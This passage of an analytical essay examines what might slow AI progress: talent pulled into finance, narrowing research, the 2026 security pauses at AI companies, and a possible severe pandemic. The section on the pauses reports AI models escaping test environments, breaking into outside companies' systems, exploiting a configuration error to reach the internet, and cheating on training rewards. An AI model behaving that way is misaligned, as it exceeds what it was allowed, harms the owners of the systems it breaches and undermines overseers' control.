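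Finance has drawn people away for longer. Thomas Philippon and Ariell Reshef (2012) found that American finance workers earned about the same as equally educated people elsewhere until 1990, but 50 per cent more by 2006. Stephen Cecchetti and Enisse Kharroubi (2015), in *Why Does Financial Sector Growth Crowd Out Real Economic Growth?*, compared manufacturing industries across rich countries. When finance boomed, productivity grew more slowly in the industries that did the most research, by roughly two percentage points a year in their comparison of extreme cases. They think competition for skilled workers is part of the reason. But a financial boom also changes which companies can borrow, so we can't attribute the whole effect to a loss of scientists.

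Pian Shu's study of MIT graduates from 1994 to 2012 weakens the case further. Among science and engineering graduates, those with higher marks were more likely to obtain patents later and less likely to take a first job in finance. Banks may therefore have hired many clever people but not those most likely to invent something.

In 1993 Peter Brown and Robert Mercer, who had led IBM's work on statistical translation, left for the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies. Other researchers didn't have IBM's software, and the method spread slowly until a small team rebuilt the software at a Johns Hopkins University summer workshop in 1999. One case can't establish a general rule, but here the gap lasted about six years, and the rebuilding took only a few weeks once somebody tried.

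Advertising is the weakest of the three examples. Nobody seems to have measured what the best programmers of the 2000s would have discovered if, as people often lament, they had not spent their time working on advertising. Improving Google's advertisements also helped to pay for AI research. In 2017 Google earned about 86 per cent of its revenue from advertising, and its parent company spent $16.6 billion on research and development. That year Google's researchers published the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

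### Szilard's foundation

Scientists can stop doing research without changing field or employer if other duties keep them busy enough. The physicist Leo Szilard, who first conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, satirized this in "The Mark Gable Foundation", a story he dated 1948 and published in 1961. Mark Gable, a rich man who thinks science is moving too fast, asks the narrator how to slow it down. In the passage that circulates as *how to retard science*, the narrator recommends a foundation that gives away thirty million dollars a year. Ten committees of twelve scientists each would judge the applications. The narrator advises Gable to recruit the most active researchers for these committees and pay the very best $50,000 a year to chair them.

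Wonkhe's *Redesigning the research system handout* (2024) reprints the narrator's two reasons why this would work. First, the best scientists would be reading applications instead of working in their laboratories. Second, everybody who needed money would choose safe problems that were sure to produce a publication, until science became "something like a parlour game".

The second reason is much stronger. Science could cope with losing the 120 people on ten committees of twelve, but every applicant in the country would have to please them. Szilard's scientists are also alive and control the funding, unlike the dead star scientists whose fields attracted so many newcomers.

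Danielle Herbert, Adrian Barnett and colleagues estimated in 2013 that Australian researchers had spent 550 working years preparing one year's proposals to the country's main medical research fund, which rejected about four-fifths of them. Pierre Azoulay, Gustavo Manso and Joshua Graff Zivin compared American biologists on ordinary government grants with similar colleagues funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which gave long-term support and tolerated early failure. The Howard Hughes group produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate. ARPA had funded AI research in the 1960s much as the institute funded biologists, but the demand for military justification in 1973 moved the field some way towards Mark Gable's model.

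AI conferences now face a version of the same problem. They receive so many papers that several leading conferences require authors to review more when they submit more. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) simulates this rule with 100 scientists, five of whom write ten times as many papers as the rest. Those five came to dominate the reviewing, and the accepted papers clustered around their tastes. Lu and colleagues adjusted the model's settings by hand and present it as an illustration, so it shows only that Szilard's mechanism could operate here. Reviewing also takes a few weeks a year, which leaves a productive researcher most of the year for research.

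### The present flow into AI

At present AI draws people away from other fields. Lu and colleagues followed 3.7 million computer scientists from 1990 to 2025 and sorted their papers into AI, systems and theory. They counted 918,862 switches between these areas, 54 per cent of them into AI. More people entered AI than left it every year, including during the second AI winter. AI's share of computer-science papers rose from 40 per cent in 2017 to over 55 per cent in 2025.

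The 54 per cent amounts to about 494,000 moves into AI. The other 424,000 moves include all those out of AI, as well as those between systems and theory. Up to six moves out of AI may therefore have occurred for every seven into it. Someone who alternates between two subjects also counts as a new switch each time. These figures suggest that many researchers moved in both directions, with a steady gain for AI. The count leaves out students and people from outside computer science, who may have contributed more to AI's growth.

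The most likely to switch were mid-career researchers who published more than about four-fifths of their colleagues did. They left a field in which they had a reputation and probably incurred the pivot penalty. This is strong evidence that another field can draw able people away from a field such as computer networking, but not that one can draw them away from AI.

*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) also reports net movement into AI, with gains of 241 from computer vision, 213 from computer networks and 116 from information systems. Part of this may be relabelling, since many people already regard computer vision as AI. The same analysis found that people moved steadily into AI from statistical physics, molecular biology and electrical engineering. Physicists who might have gone into finance thirty years ago can now also find well-paid work in AI.

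Within AI, researchers have moved from universities to companies. In 2011 new AI PhDs in North America split about equally between the two, according to figures that Stanford HAI published in 2024. By 2022 about 70 per cent went to companies and 20 per cent to universities. Companies can offer more pay and more computing power. But with far more of its people on company payrolls, the field is more exposed to a slump than it was when expert systems failed. In that slump, start-ups closed within a few years, while most professors kept their posts and universities preserved knowledge that companies would no longer pay for.

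A collapse in investment is therefore the most likely way for the flow of researchers into AI to reverse. They would probably spread across other industries rather than move to one rival field. The collapse would also cut spending on chips, which might matter more than the loss of researchers. A government could deliberately move researchers to other work, as governments did with scientists in the world wars, or another science could become so exciting that young people preferred it. Stricter immigration rules would mostly move researchers from one country to another.

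The number of researchers would have to fall a long way to slow AI progress much by itself. If it had been growing by 10 per cent a year and then stopped growing, the annual growth rate of research effort would fall by only about three percentage points, with salaries at about a third of research spending. Progress would slow much more if researchers were scarcer than chips and chips couldn't replace them. But to draw researchers away, a rival field would have to keep outbidding the AI companies for years, and the companies would have a strong incentive to raise their offers.

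## Shifts of effort within AI: language models and security work

AI researchers can change direction without leaving the field. Since about 2020 many have moved to large language models, and some critics think this took people and money away from better routes to AGI. In 2026 two leading language-model companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, also postponed training and put more effort into securing their models. Nobody lost the ability to do the original research in either case, so the question is how long each shift delayed it.

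### The charge against language models

In June 2024 François Chollet, who created the AI programming library Keras, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by "probably like 5-10 years". He said OpenAI had led other leading laboratories to stop publishing their best results, and that its success had drawn so much money and attention to language models that little was left for anything else. He thought most of that effort was misdirected because he saw language models as an off-ramp from the road to AGI.

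Chollet favours program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that explains a few examples and then applies it to new cases. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, wants AI to learn how the physical world behaves, largely from video, so that it can predict the results of its own actions. He still considers language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to a September 2026 report in the French magazine *Alliancy*.

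Chollet's figure of five to ten years must include future years in which other approaches stay neglected, because even a complete halt to useful work on AGI in 2020 would have caused a delay of only four years by the time he spoke. At the growth rate in the earlier model, a lasting diversion would have to take at least 63 per cent of the effort on the better route to cause a five-year delay, and 86 per cent to cause a ten-year one.

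Chollet's estimate makes sense only if AGI is still some way off. When OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If Brockman is right, Chollet's figure implies that somebody would have built AGI between 2016 and 2021 had OpenAI not delayed it, which is very hard to believe.

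### The cost of secrecy

Chollet was right that companies had become more secretive. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, its training data and the hardware used. Rajiv Movva and colleagues examined about 17,000 papers on language models from 2018 to 2023 and found that companies' share of the papers fell in 2023, largely because Google and other big firms published less.

Losing access to leading research can do serious harm, as it did to American biochemists cut off from German journals in the First World War. But company secrets leak more easily than German research did then, because engineers change jobs and anyone can study a rival's product. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of its "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering, and gave few details of the model's training. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published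 a method with similar results.

That is only one technique, and a famous one that many people were trying to copy. A secret that outsiders don't know exists could take much longer to rediscover. Still, this example suggests that secrecy delays the most important advances by months, and it would take many such delays to add up to five years.

### Whether AI research has narrowed

Chollet's second reason holds only if researchers have put less effort into other approaches. Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos looked for signs of this in *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (2020). They sorted AI papers by topic and measured diversity, which rises when a field covers more topics, spreads its work more evenly among them or includes topics that differ more from each other. Diversity had stopped growing in the years before their study. Companies' research was less diverse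 and more influential than universities', and concentrated on deep learning (neural networks with many layers), which needs a lot of data and computing power.

Their data come from before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so ChatGPT can't have caused this narrowing. The narrowing also favoured deep learning in general, which includes the methods LeCun wants to use.

In 2021, Bernard Koch and colleagues found that researchers working on the same task increasingly used the same few datasets. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all the uses they counted. Sharing datasets makes results easier to compare, but it may discourage work on methods that do badly on them.

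The study by Movva and colleagues gives the most direct evidence that language models attracted researchers. In 2023, about half of the first authors on language model papers were newcomers from other parts of computer science. The study doesn't show how many of them would otherwise have worked on program synthesis or on AI that learns from video, and most of them probably would have done neither.

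A field's share of AI research can shrink while the amount of work in it grows. Suppose alternatives to language models once received 20 per cent of spending on AI and now receive 4 per cent of a total ten times as large, so their funding has doubled. LeCun's own company, AMI Labs, raised about a billion dollars in March 2026, which would have been hard to imagine before language models made investors enthusiastic about AI. Work on alternatives may still have suffered if the boom made skilled people and chips too expensive.

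### Chollet's own tests

In 2019 Chollet published a set of puzzles, now known as ARC-AGI-1, that provided a way to test whether language models are a dead end. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old answers shouldn't help. *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI* recounts that Chollet doubted larger language models would solve the puzzles but accepted that this was an empirical question.

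Within a week of the podcast, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt solved about half of a public set of the puzzles. He had OpenAI's GPT-4o write thousands of small programs for each puzzle and kept those that fitted the examples. This was program synthesis using a language model, so the two approaches were less separate than Chollet implied. In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 per cent on a non-public set. Chollet called this a breakthrough, and guessed that o3 was searching through possible lines of reasoning much as program synthesis searches through programs.

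The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, has since released two harder tests. ARC-AGI-2 uses the same kind of grids with more complicated rules. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games without instructions, so the player has to discover the goal as well as the rules. Its scores depend on how few moves a player needs compared with people, who can solve all the games. The foundation published or verified these scores:

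| Date | Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | all systems at launch | below 5% |
| July 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Grok 4 | 16% |
| December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54% |
| February 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 85% |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 5 | 30% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
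| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, provider's features | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% |

The last two rows describe the same model on the same day, tested with different harnesses. A harness is the software that presents the game to the model and passes back its moves. ARC Prize treats the score on its standard harness as the fair one for comparing models. The other harness let Astra use OpenAI's features for managing the information a model works with during a long task. The gap between 62.7 and 99.9 per cent therefore reflects the change of harness rather than progress over time, and it suggests that much of Astra's remaining difficulty was in keeping track of the game.

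These results are strong evidence that language models are not a dead end. Chollet designed the tests to expose what language models lacked, yet systems built on language models went from scoring near zero to earning most of the available points within a year on ARC-AGI-2 and within six months on ARC-AGI-3.

Chollet may still have been right that making language models larger would not be enough, even if he was wrong that they led nowhere. The makers of the successful systems also trained them to reason at length. When ARC-AGI-2 appeared, language models that answered without such reasoning scored about zero.

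The companies may also have trained their models for this kind of test. In 2025 ARC Prize noticed that Gemini 3 used the puzzles' usual colour code in its reasoning although the prompt did not mention it, which suggests that the model had seen many such puzzles in training. The near-zero scores on ARC-AGI-3 only a month after 85 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 also suggest that skill with the grids did not carry over well to the games. But a method that needs months of extra work for each new kind of problem can still achieve a lot if that time keeps shrinking.

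ARC-AGI scores are less relevant to LeCun's objection. He doubts that language models can learn how the physical world behaves, and ARC-AGI's games, which are played on small grids, involve very little physics.

No benchmark score can show how fast the neglected routes would have been, because that would require a comparison with a world in which program synthesis had received most of the money since 2020. Even if Chollet or LeCun now succeeds with a different method, that won't prove the method would have worked sooner, because he will have had chips and coding assistants that the language-model boom paid for. Language models may have been a slower route to AGI than some alternative, but nobody has measured a delay of five to ten years or any other length.

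### From building models to securing them

The shift towards security in 2026 is easier to measure because the companies published dates and, in Anthropic's case, staff numbers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort that began in early April. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

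In April Anthropic also froze changes to its environments for reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. The freeze lasted about a month, and the company found problems in more than a tenth of the environments, including broken tasks and tasks where a model could earn rewards by cheating.

The summer pauses followed security failures. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. By the end of August most of this training had resumed, but some environments were still waiting for review.

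OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August, while some smaller experiments remained on hold. Astra came out on 3 September. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", but neither post gives the number of staff who moved.

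A second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* (2026). It now trains its most advanced models without internet access. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* (2026) reports that this will continue until the company thinks its safeguards are adequate.

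Anthropic announced the longest delay on 30 November. It had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident had prompted the delay and that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would extend it if necessary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees were moving. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expected it to make up for some of the delay.

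The April reassignments were a diversion, because people changed jobs while the company kept training models. OpenAI's two stops were deliberate pauses, in which its researchers kept their jobs but for a time couldn't run the training they had planned. Anthropic's November decision was both a diversion and a pause. In Chalmers's terms, the pauses are a mild form of disinclination, since the companies could have continued but chose to wait.

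### How much progress a few weeks are worth

The UK AI Security Institute reported in May 2026 that the length of cybersecurity tasks AI can complete with 80 per cent reliability was doubling about every 4.7 months. If AI in general is improving at that rate, then after a complete six-week stop it could handle eight-hour tasks when it would otherwise have handled ten-hour ones. OpenAI's two pauses totalled 25 days, and a complete stop of that length would reduce the ten hours to a little under nine. The real losses were probably smaller, because other research continued and the companies could keep adding chips.

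Pauses also lose more progress when AI is developing faster. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, a six-week pause now loses about as much progress as a twelve-week pause would have then, though it would still delay a singularity by no more than six weeks.

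The new safeguards could cause a longer delay than the pauses. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the work it monitors. If that applied to all of a company's research, and the company's computing power grew 3.3-fold a year, like the world's stock of AI chips, it would be up to eight weeks behind where it would otherwise be for as long as the monitoring continued. The monitoring covers only part of the research, so the actual delay should be shorter.

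Some security work also helps build better models. Anthropic's engineers repaired or removed broken training tasks during the April freeze, and a model learns little from a task that nobody can solve. But better security may slow progress elsewhere, because a stolen model would help a competitor catch up.

One company's pause can delay the most advanced AI only until a competitor catches up. A six-week pause by a company two months ahead delays the next advance by six weeks, but if the company is only two weeks ahead, the runner-up gets there first and the delay is two weeks. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also thinks stopping AI development altogether is "infeasible and undesirable".

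The blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026) questions whether outsiders can confirm Anthropic's delay, since none of them saw the original schedule. It also notes that the company released new models on 22 September and 9 November. But Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock-market listing documents, where a false statement carries legal risk, so even this post accepts that something was postponed. The releases don't contradict that, because a delay to pretraining affects models due later.

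A waiting period for every new model could have a much larger effect than a single pause. Anthropic has said that after training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using it for research to make future models more capable. In the same blog post, Anthropic said it wants Congress to require all leading companies to wait 60 to 90 days. In the earlier example of an intelligence explosion, each generation of machines was 10 per cent more capable than the last, and a hundredfold gain took 49 generations. A 14-day wait before each generation would add nearly two years, and waits of 60 to 90 days would add eight to twelve. If each generation were twice as capable as the last, a hundredfold gain would take only seven, and the longer waits would add 14 to 21 months.

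Companies could shorten these delays by continuing research with older models while they wait. The rule would also have to apply to every serious competitor. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit working on AI standards, made a similar point about the summer's pauses in an interview with Fortune (2026). He called them a good first step, but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of companies deciding case by case when to slow down.

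## A severe pandemic in the late 2020s

A deadly pandemic would last longer than the pauses of 2026, which lasted weeks and ended when the companies chose, and the companies would have little control over when it ended. COVID-19 probably sped up or delayed later AI advances by less than a year, but it killed only about one person in 500. A disease that killed one in 50, or one in five, would also threaten the factories, power stations and data centres that AI research depends on.

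### How likely a severe pandemic is

In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021), Marani, Katul and colleagues collected records of 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. They define an epidemic's intensity as the average share of the world's population it killed per year. The 1918 influenza, the most intense in the record, killed 5.7 people per 1,000 per year. COVID-19 killed about 0.33 per 1,000 per year in its first 72 weeks.

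Marani and colleagues estimate that an epidemic ten times as intense as another is only about five times as rare. They assume that the distribution of intensities has kept the same shape for four centuries, while the number of new epidemics per year has varied ninefold. They consider it possible that new diseases will emerge three times as often in the coming decades, in which case an epidemic like that of 1918 would occur about every 127 years instead of every 400.

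Another approach is to ask people for estimates. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports on the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) and 80 experts debated the dangers of this century. They estimated the chance that a pathogen would kill more than 1 per cent of humanity within five years. In a separate survey, they gave odds for a "catastrophe" (at least 10 per cent of humanity dies within five years) and for "extinction" (fewer than 5,000 people survive).

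The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, later studied AI's effect on these risks. For its *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

| Event | Source | Period | Probability |
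|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic at least as intense as COVID-19 | Marani and colleagues | one year | 1.7% |
| Epidemic at least as intense as the 1918 influenza | Marani and colleagues | one year | 0.25% |
| Natural pathogen kills over 1% of humanity | Williams | to 2100 | superforecasters 3.6%, biorisk experts 8.1% |
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% | Williams | to 2100 | superforecasters 4%, biorisk experts 10.3% |
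| Natural pathogen kills at least 10% | Williams | to 2100 | superforecasters 1%, biorisk experts 0.85% |
| Engineered pathogen kills at least 10% | Williams | to 2100 | superforecasters 0.8%, biorisk experts 3% |
| Natural pathogen causes extinction | Williams | to 2100 | superforecasters 0.0018%, biorisk experts 0.01% |
| Engineered pathogen causes extinction | Williams | to 2100 | superforecasters 0.01%, biorisk experts 1% |
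| Human-caused epidemic kills over 100,000 people | Forecasting Research Institute | 2028 | experts 0.3%, or 1.5% with certain AI abilities |

The thresholds differ too much for the percentages to be compared directly. A hundred thousand deaths is about 0.001 per cent of humanity, and COVID-19 had passed that number by mid-April 2020. Most epidemics that meet the 2025 study's definition might have little effect on AI research.

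Estimates for very deadly pandemics are easier to compare as yearly rates. If we combine natural and engineered pathogens and spread the risk evenly to 2100, the superforecasters' odds of a catastrophe are about 1 in 4,300 a year, and the biorisk experts' are about 1 in 2,000. Extending the historical curve well beyond the severity of the 1918 flu gives yearly odds of about 1 in 3,100 for an epidemic that kills a tenth of humanity in a single year. In a conference abstract, Marani and colleagues estimated that a pandemic that kills most of humanity comes more than once in 12,000 years, even if a vaccine or treatment takes only a year to arrive.

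This agreement is partly luck, because the historical curve includes no engineered pathogens and no data in the range that matters most. It also leaves out every epidemic that a vaccine or effective treatment ended, so it shows only how diseases spread and kill when medicine can't stop them. The forecasters did allow for medicine. Their teams mostly started from a historical rate that implied a 20 to 24 per cent chance of a natural pathogen killing over 1 per cent of humanity by 2100, but the superforecasters' median is about a sixth of that. The biorisk experts' figures for catastrophe and extinction come from only seven people, none of whom had to give reasons.

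The historical curve implies a chance of about 0.75 per cent that an epidemic as intense as that of 1918 will occur between 2027 and 2029, and 0.1 per cent for one that kills a tenth of humanity in a year. A forecaster predicting AI in 2029 could reasonably ignore risks this small. Human-caused epidemics add to the total, and AI may change how likely they are.

### AI as a danger and a defence

In the 2025 study, the median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3 per cent, or 1.5 per cent if AI could match the best of several teams of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach this level after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers would therefore put the risk for 2028 at 1.5 per cent.

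A later survey suggests that people don't take them literally. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters a slightly broader question. The median was again 0.3 per cent, although o3 had already passed the test. After the forecasters learned that AI models from mid-2025 had given novices no statistically significant help with laboratory work in a randomised trial, the median fell to 0.2 per cent.

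Perhaps people exaggerate when they imagine a new ability and calm down once it arrives, or perhaps a written test measures something other than laboratory skill. The trial's result may not hold for the late 2020s, because AI models have improved a good deal since then. If AI made novices five times as successful in a future trial, the forecasters would put the risk at 0.7 per cent. Their estimates also varied enormously, with the middle half of answers in the first survey ranging from 0.005 to 1 per cent.

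In the 2025 estimates, the experts put the risk at 1.25 per cent in a scenario where AI had given half of all non-experts a dangerous laboratory skill. They lowered it to 0.4 per cent if AI companies secured their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers.

AI could also help end a pandemic. *Risky Business*, from the security nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes AI agents that could work with laboratory robots to speed up biological discovery. It also warns that this automation makes experiments in general easier to carry out, including harmful ones. Several teams in the 2022 tournament thought creating a dangerous pathogen would be easier than defending against one.

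Vaccine design is probably the step AI can speed up most easily, but it is already fast. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, and the company and its regulators spent most of the year on testing and production. If a disease kills at a steady rate, a vaccine that arrives after six months instead of twelve halves the deaths, but saving two days on design hardly changes them.

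Progress in AI could therefore bring about its own interruption. The overall chance depends on how long the danger lasts as well as on how high it is. With a constant hazard rate h (the chance per year), the chance of at least one such epidemic in T years is

1 − e^(−hT)

A yearly risk of 1.5 per cent over three years gives about a 4.4 per cent chance of a human-caused epidemic, and so does a yearly risk of 0.3 per cent over fifteen years. So fast progress might raise the yearly risk fivefold without making such an epidemic any more likely to come before a singularity. The worst combination is AI that becomes good enough to help attackers and then improves slowly, because the higher risk lasts for many years.

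A pandemic wouldn't remove this danger either. It could stop companies from training new models, but the models that helped cause it would still exist.

### From researchers to data centres

AI researchers can do most of their work from home, and computer scientists lost comparatively few working hours in 2020. A laboratory could run for months with almost nobody in the building. Replacing researchers who died would take longer, but hundreds of thousands of computer scientists already move between neighbouring fields, and many could learn AI research within a year or two. Skills that only a company's own staff have, such as keeping a very large training run stable, would be harder to recover.

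Chip factories are more fragile because an advanced chip takes about three months and many hundreds of steps to make, and engineers have to keep adjusting the machines. However, an advanced plant has few people on the floor when it is running, since overhead carriers move the silicon wafers between machines. During Shanghai's lockdown in 2022, chipmakers kept production going with staff who slept at the plant.

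Suppose a plant depends on 50 specialised skills, and three people have each one. If each person independently has a 2 per cent chance of dying, the chance that at least one skill is lost completely is about 1 in 2,500. If each has a 20 per cent chance of dying, it is one in three. If half the staff stay away because they are ill, frightened or caring for relatives, the plant will almost certainly lack at least one skill until some of them return. A real plant could ask suppliers or retired engineers for help, but in a pandemic they would be just as likely to be ill. The machines that print the finest patterns come from a single Dutch company, ASML, whose specialists also help to maintain them, so closed borders could stop a plant even if its own staff are healthy.

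A power station can run for weeks with a small crew. In the spring of 2020, some of the people who control New York State's grid lived at work to avoid catching COVID-19. Fuel may run out sooner than staff. Gas-fired stations mostly burn gas as the pipeline delivers it, while coal stations usually keep a few weeks' supply on site. A nuclear reactor runs for 18 to 24 months between refuellings, but each refuelling needs hundreds of extra workers. Training a licensed reactor operator takes about two years. If a country lost a fifth of its operators, it could close some stations and ration electricity, and data centres would then have to compete with hospitals and water pumps for power.

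Data centres need few workers for the amount of computing they do. Meta reported that in 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 processors, 419 unexpected failures interrupted the work, but staff had to intervene significantly only three times, and software handled the rest. More than half of the failures involved the processors. If all of these had been permanent and nobody had replaced anything, the cluster would have lost about a tenth of its processors in a year. An unattended data centre would therefore lose capacity fairly slowly as long as the power and cooling stayed on. If the grid failed, it would depend on diesel generators, which typically have fuel for only a few days.

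### A pandemic compared with a war over Taiwan

TSMC makes more than 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips, according to *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* (Klingler-Vidra, 2026). It has begun to produce them in Arizona too, but on a much smaller scale than in Taiwan. The industry analyst Handel Jones gave the New York Times figures of about 30,000 wafers a month in Arizona and 250,000 to 300,000 advanced wafers a month in Taiwan, as Taiwan's United Daily News reported in *紐時：輝達、蘋果仍仰賴台製晶片 台積電亞利桑那廠難改變現況* (2026). Jones puts Arizona's share of TSMC's supply at 10 to 12 per cent.

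Even that share overstates how far Arizona could replace Taiwan. Only TSMC's plants in Taiwan make its two newest generations of chips, which include Nvidia's latest AI processor, Rubin. Chips made in Arizona still have to go to Taiwan for packaging, which turns a bare chip into a usable component.

If a war closed every factory in Taiwan, the chips already in data centres would keep working, but very few new ones would be made. At the recent growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, companies add 2.3 times their starting stock of chips each year. With only a tenth of those new chips, the stock would grow by 23 per cent. This estimate assumes that someone outside Taiwan could package the chips, and it leaves out the smaller supply from TSMC's competitors.

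Replacing the factories would take years. TSMC announced its Arizona project in 2020, and IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026) dates the first factory's volume production to late 2024. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that production was still increasing in July 2026. The second factory should start volume production in the second half of 2027. The economist Lien Hsien-ming thinks less than 15 per cent of TSMC's most advanced production is likely to be in the United States by 2029 (IntelliNews, *Limited shift of TSMC's advanced chips to US expected*, 2026). TSMC did all this building in peacetime, with its Taiwanese engineers available to help. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, attributes Taiwan's lead to its cluster of specialised companies and its skilled workforce, and a war could scatter both.

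A pandemic would weaken every factory at once without destroying any. A disease that killed 2 per cent of people would almost certainly harm chip production less than a war that closed Taiwan's factories. But after a war, American, Dutch and Japanese companies would still have their staff and could concentrate on rebuilding, whereas a pandemic that killed 20 per cent would leave TSMC, ASML and the makers of specialised chemicals all looking for engineers at the same time.

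The disease might not reach every site at the same time, though. Taiwan kept COVID-19 almost entirely out until the spring of 2021, and strict border controls could protect its factories again. But the factories would still need supplies from abroad. Taiwan generates more than two-fifths of its electricity from imported gas and stores no more than about two weeks' supply, so healthy engineers wouldn't be enough to keep the factories running if gas shipments stopped.

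### Whether AI research would carry on without people

A pandemic would take people away from research but leave computers running, so it would cause less disruption if AI systems could continue the work. In September 2026, two leading companies published measurements relevant to whether AI systems could do so.

Anthropic's index rates AI's role in a task from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) reports that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leads" refers to AL4, where Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. AI at least collaborates closely with people on more than 90 per cent of the work, but none of the work is at AL5. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) acknowledges that AI cannot yet design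 and develop its own successor without people.

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in mid-August AI agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in OpenAI's research organisation. But people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. People also still chose the research priorities, and high-level planning made up only a tiny part of the agents' output.

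If an agent had an even chance of finishing such a task without help, which is a generous assumption, it would complete ten in a row about once in a thousand attempts. An agent left alone might do better, since people may sometimes have intervened only because they were watching. But the figure covers only tasks that succeeded, and somebody would still have to decide what the results mean for a series of small tasks to amount to a research programme.

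Outsiders can't check most of these numbers. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) adds that Anthropic itself admits the industry has no standard method and that AI systems help to judge the work of AI systems. Companies also have reasons to report either a high figure, which impresses investors, or a low one, which reassures people who worry about losing control.

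If all the researchers disappeared tomorrow, the agents would probably finish their current tasks within a day or so and then do little of value. Losing a tenth of the researchers would reduce the total work by only 2.4 per cent if an agent's day were worth as much as a person's and the survivors could direct all the agents. If each researcher could direct only a fixed number of agents, the total would fall by the full 10 per cent. The loss would probably be nearer to 10 per cent, because a day of an agent's time is worth less than a day of a skilled researcher's.

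Supervision could also become a bottleneck. Anthropic's monitoring software passes about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers. If too few reviewers came to work, the company would have to shut down some of its agents or let them run with less oversight.

These limits may not last until the pandemic imagined here. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. If it succeeds, a pandemic later that year would harm AI research mainly by interrupting the supply of chips and electricity.

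### If one person in 50 dies

Consider a pandemic that begins in early 2028 and kills 2 per cent of the world's population over two years, somewhat more than the 1918 influenza did on the estimate behind the historical curve. By that curve, an epidemic this intense comes about once in 600 years. Assume that:

- researchers lose 30 per cent of their working time for a year, which is worse and much longer than in 2020
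- chip factories produce half of what they had planned for six months, then return to normal growth
- power stations and data centres keep running
- investors keep paying

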